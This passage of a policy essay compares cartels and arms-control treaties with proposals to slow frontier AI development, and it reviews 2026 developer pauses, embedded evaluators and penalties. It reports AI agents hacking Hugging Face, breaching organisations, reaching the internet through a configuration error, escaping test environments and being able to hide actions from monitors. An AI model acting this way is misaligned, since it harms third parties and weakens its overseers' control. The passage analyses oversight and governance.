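Retaliation may not have caused the collapses, since a cartel in trouble has more to retaliate against, and a threat that works never has to be carried out. The bromine cartel shows that threats could matter. When war stopped German producers from exporting, they could no longer punish the American firm Dow, which began selling in the territories reserved for them. Still, the evidence fits poorly with Green and Porter's theory that occasional price wars keep a cartel stable, and Levenstein and Suslow conclude that an actual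 price war is rarely a sign of a successful cartel.

Cartels were more likely to collapse when a member earned too little to cover its interest payments, which fits the prediction that impatient members make cartels less stable. Market interest rates, however, had no measurable effect. An AI developer that will run out of money unless its next model impresses investors may be as impatient as those cartel members.

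### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning large fleets that they could barely afford. Their treaty with France and Italy, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), capped the replacement tonnage of each navy's *capital ships*, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and the British Empire could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Most surplus ships had to be made unfit for combat within six months, and either destroyed or converted into targets within 18 months.

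The treaty had no inspectors and no penalties. Governments relied on published budgets, naval attachés and the fact that a battleship takes years to build in a shipyard. If one government broke the treaty, the others could start building again.

This threat was much greater for Japan, which had demanded 70% of the American tonnage but accepted 60%. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, quotes Japanese naval officials who gave way because they expected a much fiercer race if the talks failed and knew that Japan could not match American production. In the invented example, by contrast, a general race harms every developer equally.

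In return, the United States and Britain promised Japan that they would not build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Hong Kong, which made it harder for either country to fight near Japan.

Costlow, who is sceptical of arms control, thinks the treaty mostly confirmed cuts that governments had already decided to make. Britain had been planning since 1919 on the assumption that it would not fight a great war for ten years, and Japan's navy minister already wanted to scrap a building plan that his country couldn't afford. If Costlow is right, the treaty is weaker evidence that agreements can restrain rivals who are eager to race. The treaty may still have helped, because a government that wants to save money will hesitate to make cuts if its rivals might keep building.

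Navies kept competing in whatever the treaty did not limit. It capped the size of cruisers, but Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes that it did not limit their number. Japan built heavy cruisers that its navy intended to use in place of battleships. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the halt on new capital ships through 1936 and limited the smaller ships of the three largest navies.

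Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the limits expired two years later. Its naval hardliners had resented the lower ratio from the day Japan accepted it, and by 1934 they had much more power. Costlow adds that Britain and the United States were slow to rearm, and that by 1941 Japan saw a brief chance to strike before the American fleet outgrew its own. Historians disagree about how much of this to blame on the treaty. But a threat to resume an arms race is weaker if the parties making it have let their shipyards run down, or if others expect them to hesitate.

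### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol first limited a few related chemicals, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and spray cans. It originally required richer countries to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required them to phase out CFCs completely by 1996 and gave poorer countries until 2010.

The United States stood to gain from restraint whatever other countries did, so it hardly faced a prisoner's dilemma. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the cuts would cost about $21 billion and be worth more than $1.3 trillion to Americans even if no other country made them, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. In the terms of the invented example, *v* was far below *h*. Substitutes were also on the way, and the largest producer, DuPont, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

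Other countries had less to gain, and the protocol changed their payoffs by restricting trade. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the protocol, and later had to stop selling CFCs to them and stop importing their goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country outside the protocol could avoid these restrictions by meeting the same limits as members.

Members also set up a fund in 1990 to cover the extra cost of switching for poorer countries. It started with $160 million for three years, and donors promised another $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. That was a small sum for bringing in two countries whose growing demand for refrigerators could have cancelled out much of what the members achieved.

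When Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss the Montreal Protocol's deadline for ending CFC production, the other members restricted its CFC exports, made aid depend on its progress and paid to close its factories. Russia stopped producing CFCs in 2000.

Members of the Montreal Protocol report their own production and trade, so a country can leave a breach out of its reports, but air measurements can still detect the emissions. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that global emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell. Nobody located the rest of the increase, because most of the world had no monitoring stations close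 enough.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to keep nuclear weapons. All other members promise never to acquire them. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a vague promise that the five will eventually disarm.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. If they find a breach, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Each of the five nuclear powers has a veto on the Council and can block sanctions against itself.

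In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are now nine. India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined, broke the rules, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa built six bombs in secret, dismantled them and joined in 1991. The treaty is not the only reason so few countries have nuclear weapons, because many never wanted them and others had an American promise of protection.

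North Korea also shows that detecting a breach early may not be enough to stop it. Inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium in 1992, more than a decade before it left the treaty. But a military response was extremely dangerous because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, and neither aid nor sanctions stopped the programme permanently.

Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that counting only the cases in which governments imposed sanctions understates how well sanctions work. Countries that depended on the United States and expected sanctions mostly never started a nuclear weapons programme, so the sanctions fell on countries that had less to lose or had misjudged the risk. The evidence on cartels that retaliate has the same problem, because it leaves out the cases in which the threat of retaliation prevented cheating.

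Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to begin weapons programmes, especially if they also faced security threats. Rewarding developer C with technology, as Stafford and Trager propose, carries the same danger.

### What outsiders could take from members

Outsiders ruined many cartels but none of the three treaties, probably because they threatened cartel members and treaty members in different ways. Chinese vitamin producers took customers directly from the cartel, and could sell more the higher the cartel kept its prices. India's nuclear test in 1974 gave Pakistan a strong reason to continue its own programme, but it took nothing from Mexico or Norway.

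An AI developer outside an agreement, like the vitamin producers, could win the customers that the others gave up. If governments also feared what it might build for a rival's army, they would be in Pakistan's position. An agreement among AI developers is therefore probably more vulnerable to outsiders than the NPT has been.

Members of an agreement can limit what outsiders get. The Montreal Protocol did this by restricting trade. The Washington treaty barred shipyards in member countries from building oversized warships for anyone else, and members from transferring their own warships to other navies. Because the members included the leading naval powers, outsiders had few other places to buy a modern fleet. Countries that control the supply of advanced chips could do something similar until outsiders can make good enough chips themselves.

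Agreements can also survive the loss of members. Havell found in a thesis that cartels with more firms joining and leaving were less likely to break down. The firms that came and went were mostly small members of large cartels, and the rest could carry on without them. Japan's departure from the naval treaties was different, because neither Britain nor the United States would accept limits for long while Japan built warships freely.

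### Whether penalties or payments did more

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of these agreements. It used trade restrictions as penalties and also made payments from a fund, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Scott Barrett, whose treaty models appeared earlier, gives much of the credit to the trade restrictions. The fund probably mattered more for China and India, which had large home markets and had asked for help as a condition of joining.

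Payments seem to work best when a party has only a modest reason to defect. Restraint cost China and India some money, and the extra $80 million promised if both joined helped to cover that cost. The naval powers could hardly have bought off Japanese officers who believed that the ratio endangered and humiliated their country. Penalties also failed to restrain Japan and North Korea, which both decided that they needed the weapons more than anything the other members could offer or take away.

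If AI developers mainly want revenue, payments and trade penalties might keep most of them in an agreement. A government that regards frontier AI as necessary for its survival would be much harder to keep in one.

### How long breaches stayed hidden

Some breaches of the three treaties went unnoticed for years.

| Breach | Approximate time before others found out |
|---|---|
| The Italian cruiser *Gorizia* exceeded the 10,000-ton limit | Five years, until British engineers examined it in dock at Gibraltar |
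| Factories in eastern China used banned CFC-11 | Five to six years |
| Iraq enriched uranium in secret | Nine years, until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War |

These delays are far longer than 13 months, the longest a defection can stay hidden in the invented example before restraint fails. They did not destroy the treaties, because the defectors gained slowly. One overweight cruiser could not decide a war, and the ozone layer takes decades to recover even with full compliance. Iraq might have gained a great deal from a bomb, but it did not have one when the Gulf War began.

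The median lead in frontier AI has been about seven weeks, so a breach that stayed hidden for five years would defeat any agreement. The IAEA sensibly bases its detection goals on how quickly diverted material could be made into a bomb. Ready-to-use plutonium or highly enriched uranium could become part of a bomb within weeks, so the agency aims to detect its diversion within a month. Low-enriched uranium needs much more work, so the agency allows itself a year. By the same reasoning, if a secret training run could produce a decisive lead in two months, inspectors would have to be in the data centre almost continuously.

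### Arguments about the comparison with AI

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker is fairly optimistic about inspecting AI training that needs thousands of specialised chips. He thinks that, with enough preparation, the problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. The preparation includes ways to check what chips have been doing without exposing secrets, and a partial inspection system that governments could quickly extend once they wanted to.

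In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the comparison with non-proliferation. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that the cost of matching a given model keeps falling, so governments could not enforce limits for long. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse. Their objection is stronger against a permanent ban on models of a certain capability than against an agreement to slow the most expensive training runs for a year or two, because only a few companies can afford those runs.

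Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), offer a more general way to judge such comparisons. They expect arms control to be hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and the technology is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then need so much access that they learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. Battleships were easier to inspect because they had no civilian use, and nuclear material is easier because it is in relatively few places. AI's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and the technology is widespread, although the largest training runs take place in only a few data centres. A company like Fides, which collected secrets and passed on only totals, might limit what inspections reveal.

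Large data centres are easy to see in satellite images, but the images don't show whether the chips are training a model or serving customers, or whether a training run has adequate safeguards. Once the cruiser *Gorizia* was in dry dock, British engineers could tell that it exceeded the treaty weight limit. To judge a training run, however, inspectors would need access to the developer's records and tests, and they would have to agree on what counts as safe.

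Disarmament is also easier to prove with ships than with AI models. Once the naval powers sank or broke up a battleship, a replacement would take years to build. A developer could delete a dangerous model in front of inspectors and still have a copy of its weights elsewhere, ready to use immediately.

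## What AI developers and governments have done since 2023

The heads of most leading AI companies have said they want the race to slow down. The companies' actions are better evidence than these statements of whether a developer will hold back while its rivals carry on, and of whether anyone penalizes a developer for racing.

### How the promises came to depend on rivals

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in which it promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Sixteen companies made a similar promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI (now SpaceXAI) and Zhipu, a Chinese developer. Each agreed to publish the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

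The Seoul promise did not depend on what rivals did, but it was only an announcement. Each company set its own threshold and judged for itself whether a model had crossed it, and the agreement had no penalty for breaking the promise.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards its models need. The revision allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, conclude that relaxing its own rules would not add much to it, and publicly announce the change. The clause might deter a rival from such a release if the rival does not want OpenAI to move faster. But it resembles a threat to race if anyone else does, so a single careless developer is enough to trigger it. If each of four rivals independently had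 a 10% chance per year of releasing such a system, there would be a 34% chance that OpenAI could invoke the clause within a year.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. Semafor reported that month that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. When the median lead is about seven weeks, a developer seldom has one that its engineers would call significant, so the new promise will rarely require Anthropic to pause. The new promise is also easier to believe, because the old one required Anthropic to stop while its rivals overtook it, which a company in a prisoner's dilemma would not do.

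Five months later, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to help with a slowdown, but did not ask their own employers to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist at the developer Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps to establish common knowledge that developers may need to coordinate. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. This common knowledge might be enough to get every developer to hold back in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma each would still do better by racing, even knowing that the others wanted a slowdown.

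### What the companies endorsed in September and what they promised

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026), Amodei proposes that companies first let outside evaluators work inside them. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to bring authoritarian ones into a global effort.

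Amodei committed Anthropic to only the first of these steps. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Associated Press story *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of three rival developers endorsed the essay within nine hours.

| Head of company | What he endorsed | What he promised for his own company |
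|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | All three steps | Embedded evaluators |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | Nothing |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Pacing the frontier, and federal safety standards | Embedded evaluators |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction of the essay, with details to work out | Nothing |

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied three days later. ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and had pointed to Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

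Four of the largest developers supported a slower pace, but none promised to train its models more slowly. Altman said that weekend that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That was a sacrifice, but it didn't limit what OpenAI could train.

David Sacks, a former Trump official who opposes the proposals, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal would look like a bid for rules that protect them from competitors. Sacks ignores the reason they want an agreement, since a developer in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want a law that binds everyone and still refuse to slow down first. But his dare does suggest a way to test how much they would give up alone.

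Amodei wrote that if American companies together slowed down by more than their lead over authoritarian countries, Chinese projects that hadn't slowed down would pull ahead. Epoch AI estimates that this lead averages seven months. A company that slowed down alone could be overtaken much sooner, because its nearest American rival is usually only weeks behind.

Amodei also ranked the agreements that the United States might reach with China and other rivals. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, possibly through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI could improve itself. Amodei argues that each country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing down from extremely fast to somewhat fast, and compares this to Cold War limits on missiles. The comparison works only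 if all sides slow down by about the same amount. His ranking means that the agreements governments are most likely to sign would restrain the race least, because a ban on biological weapons would barely slow a developer that wants to be first.

### What the companies stopped, and why

The companies have paused some of their work while rivals continued. Most of these pauses followed a problem at the company itself.

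| Developer, 2026 | What it stopped | For how long | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some training of its latest models for release | Two weeks | Its agents had hacked another company, Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had gained internet access |
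| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | In tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident |

Axios reported the first of these pauses in August 2026, and Anthropic described its summer pause in a post at the end of that month. Reuters reported the shelved release in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

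OpenAI's September pause is the best documented. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then sent teams of AI agents to look for other ways out. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software OpenAI used, and escaped their closed test environments. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on October 1. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

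Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, two days after the incident (Reuters), and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, the day before OpenAI resumed (9to5Google). Neither company delayed its release because OpenAI had stopped. Companies prepare such releases for months, so the timing doesn't show that either one sped up to exploit the pause. Under Alaga and Schuett's plan for coordinated pausing, the other developers would have learned of the failure and paused related work. Anthropic and Google had signed no such agreement, although both had endorsed a slower pace ten days before Claude Opus 5.5 came out.

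OpenAI said that its September pause hurt its competitive position, but the harm seems to have been modest. By late November its newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was level with Anthropic's best on Epoch AI's index. The pause lasted 11 days, which is short compared with a median lead of seven weeks, so it is weak evidence of what a three-month pause would do.

A company also has selfish reasons to stop after such an incident. If its agents break into other companies, it can face lawsuits, angry customers and an investigation. In the terms of the invented example, the harm to the developer itself may briefly exceed what it gains by racing, and then it stops regardless of what its rivals do. Such pauses are useful, but they will probably come only after a visible failure, so they would not prevent a catastrophe that came without warning. They will probably also end when the company thinks it has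 fixed the cause.

### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence that a developer may hold back alone. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities. He said the delay was not a response to a security incident, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Anthropic was level with OpenAI on Epoch AI's index at the time, so it delayed without the significant lead that its February policy sets as a condition for pausing.

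UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes how Anthropic is using the pause. Dozens of engineers who had worked on making models more capable have moved to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following. Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal. Amodei said he would extend the pause if he was not satisfied with progress on security by January. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for part of the lost time.

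A six-week delay is slightly shorter than the median lead, so it could plausibly let a rival get ahead. Anthropic had enough money to take that risk. It had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public on November 19, the largest sum ever raised in this way. Cartels were more likely to collapse when a member struggled to pay interest on its debt. Having plenty of money may likewise make cooperation easier to sustain, because a developer doesn't then need its next model to impress investors within weeks. But one short delay by a newly rich company is weak evidence of what it would do if money were tight.

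Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. During those two weeks it won't use the new model for research that makes later models more capable. In the same essay, Amodei suggested that Congress require a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The two figures are a rare measure of how much more restraint a developer will accept if its rivals have to accept it too. Anthropic is willing to wait two weeks alone, and says it would wait at least four times as long under a law. (The 14-day rule is an experiment, and Anthropic may lengthen it.)

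Amodei wrote that only a law can ensure that everyone complies, and he wants the government to have the power to block training runs and releases. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the same problem with a proposal but no delay of their own. They suggested limits on how far superintelligent systems may surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. They also wanted common standards, so that companies that take more time over safety don't lose out to faster ones. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

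Sacks objected that audits and embedded evaluators are fixed costs, which a large developer can afford but the makers of many small, specialised models cannot. That is a good argument against applying the same rules to every company, but a weaker one against rules that apply only to the most expensive training runs. However, safety advocates also worry about small models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

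Employees may also discourage developers from racing. Ya Libnan's article, which first appeared in Axios, reports that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. A developer that ignored them might lose engineers to its rivals. But those departures would slow the race only if the new employers were more careful. OpenAI has also put pressure on its staff, as three dismissed safety employees complained.

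### Whether the embedded evaluators have begun work

Evaluators with inside access to a company's training runs could shorten the time a developer can race without others noticing. By early December 2026, such evaluators had begun work at Anthropic and agreed terms with OpenAI.

Anthropic named its first partner for embedded evaluation within a week of Amodei's September essay. It said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would test its models and safeguards, and that both companies expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of work. On the same day, more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Their conditions included that evaluators control what they publish and have no other significant business with the company they evaluate.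 The second condition seems hard to reconcile with the partnership Anthropic and Accenture announced in December 2025 to bring Anthropic's models to business customers.

A month later, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun working at the company with much the same access as its own employees. METR will publish its risk assessments.

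Before that, evaluators had to negotiate over their right to publish. As of October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which relies on two people who knew about the talks. The companies feared that evaluators might take secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account did not describe all its talks, and that evaluators it already knew decided for themselves what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it removed only confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major cuts.

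In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, the company announced four assessors.

| Assessor | What it examines | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour during training, and OpenAI's monitoring | For misbehaviour, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
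| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The time limits come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

These terms give the assessors less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must tell OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees it hasn't approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds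 that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that OpenAI appears to be retreating from Altman's promise to the weaker one it made in the White House accord. Some of the details he quotes are reassuring. OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

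Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported in October that OpenAI's agents could have used one weakness to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has repaired the faults that affected its production safeguards, though the reviewers have not verified this.

For deterrence, the evaluators have two shortcomings. They judge whether a company's models and safeguards are dangerous, not whether the company is racing. They may also be too slow. If Apollo's findings came out only at the end of its four months, rivals would learn of an unsafe training run after more than twice the median lead. Evaluators could help much more if they were allowed to raise an alarm immediately, under an agreement that specified how the other developers should respond.

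### Who could make a developer pay

The most direct attempt so far to penalize a developer is California's lawsuit against OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face, which he blamed on a culture that puts growth before safety. He is asking a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up the profits from its risky practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

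According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Bonta also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The complaint mentions more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. A court might count violations differently and reach a far higher total. Either way, making developers give up profits would be a better deterrent, because it removes the gain from racing.

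OpenAI says California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The objection has some merit, since Anthropic's models had also breached three organisations. OpenAI itself also reported the 80 incidents to the attorney general. If developers learn that reporting incidents leads to penalties, they may look less hard for further incidents.

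Other measures reach more developers.

| Measure | Whom it reaches | The most it can cost them |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer models in the EU | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers active in California | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers active in New York | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
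| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Nothing |
| Inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies | Nothing unless a case follows |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Nothing |

The European fine is the largest, but its limit is three per cent of the previous year's revenue, which a leading developer takes in over 11 days. If the company is growing quickly, the limit is an even smaller share of its current revenue. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, so a fine in 2026 could hardly exceed $600 million. Press reports put annualised revenue above $40 billion in August 2026, and Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September. At those rates, OpenAI takes in $600 million in three to six days.

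If an unsafe training run gave OpenAI seven more weeks in the lead, the lead would have to raise revenue over those weeks by 6% to 11% to cover the largest fine. OpenAI's revenue over seven weeks is between $5.4 billion and $9.4 billion. If only half the extra revenue were profit, the increase would have to be 13% to 22%, but a 50% chance of escaping the fine would lower that to 6% to 11%. Nobody outside the companies knows what a lead is worth, but a gain of that size seems easily achievable, given that OpenAI's annualised revenue had at least roughly doubled in less than a year.

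The same percentage produces very different maximum fines for different developers. Alphabet, which owns Google, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. If the European Commission counted the whole group's revenue, Google could be fined $12 billion, about 20 times the maximum for OpenAI, although OpenAI probably has as much to gain from a lead.

The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. Withdrawal would hurt the developer far more than a fine, but it would also deprive European businesses of the model, which makes the threat less credible. Models that a company uses only for its own research may not be covered by the law at all, even though they could speed up the race most.

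California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. It also penalizes a developer that doesn't follow its own framework, which gives a voluntary promise some legal force. But a developer can rewrite its framework, and the penalty gives it a reason to promise less. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which is small compared with OpenAI's revenue of $40 billion a year.

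The White House accord of September 29 carries no penalties but may still have had some effect. OpenAI cited it as a reason for the new assessments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord's signatories are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chip company Nvidia. They include all five American developers that Epoch AI tracks, but no Chinese developers.

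An FTC official confirmed the agency's inquiry to Reuters on September 30. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

The US–China dialogue is the only item in the table that involves the Chinese government. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a series of talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next exchange is due by November. A reliable channel could prevent one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. The dialogue has not led either government to accept a limit on training.

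The European law applies to Chinese developers too, but only if they offer their models in Europe. American restrictions on chip exports, in place since 2022, affect their training much more directly. However, these restrictions do not deter unsafe training runs, because they apply equally to careful and careless Chinese developers.
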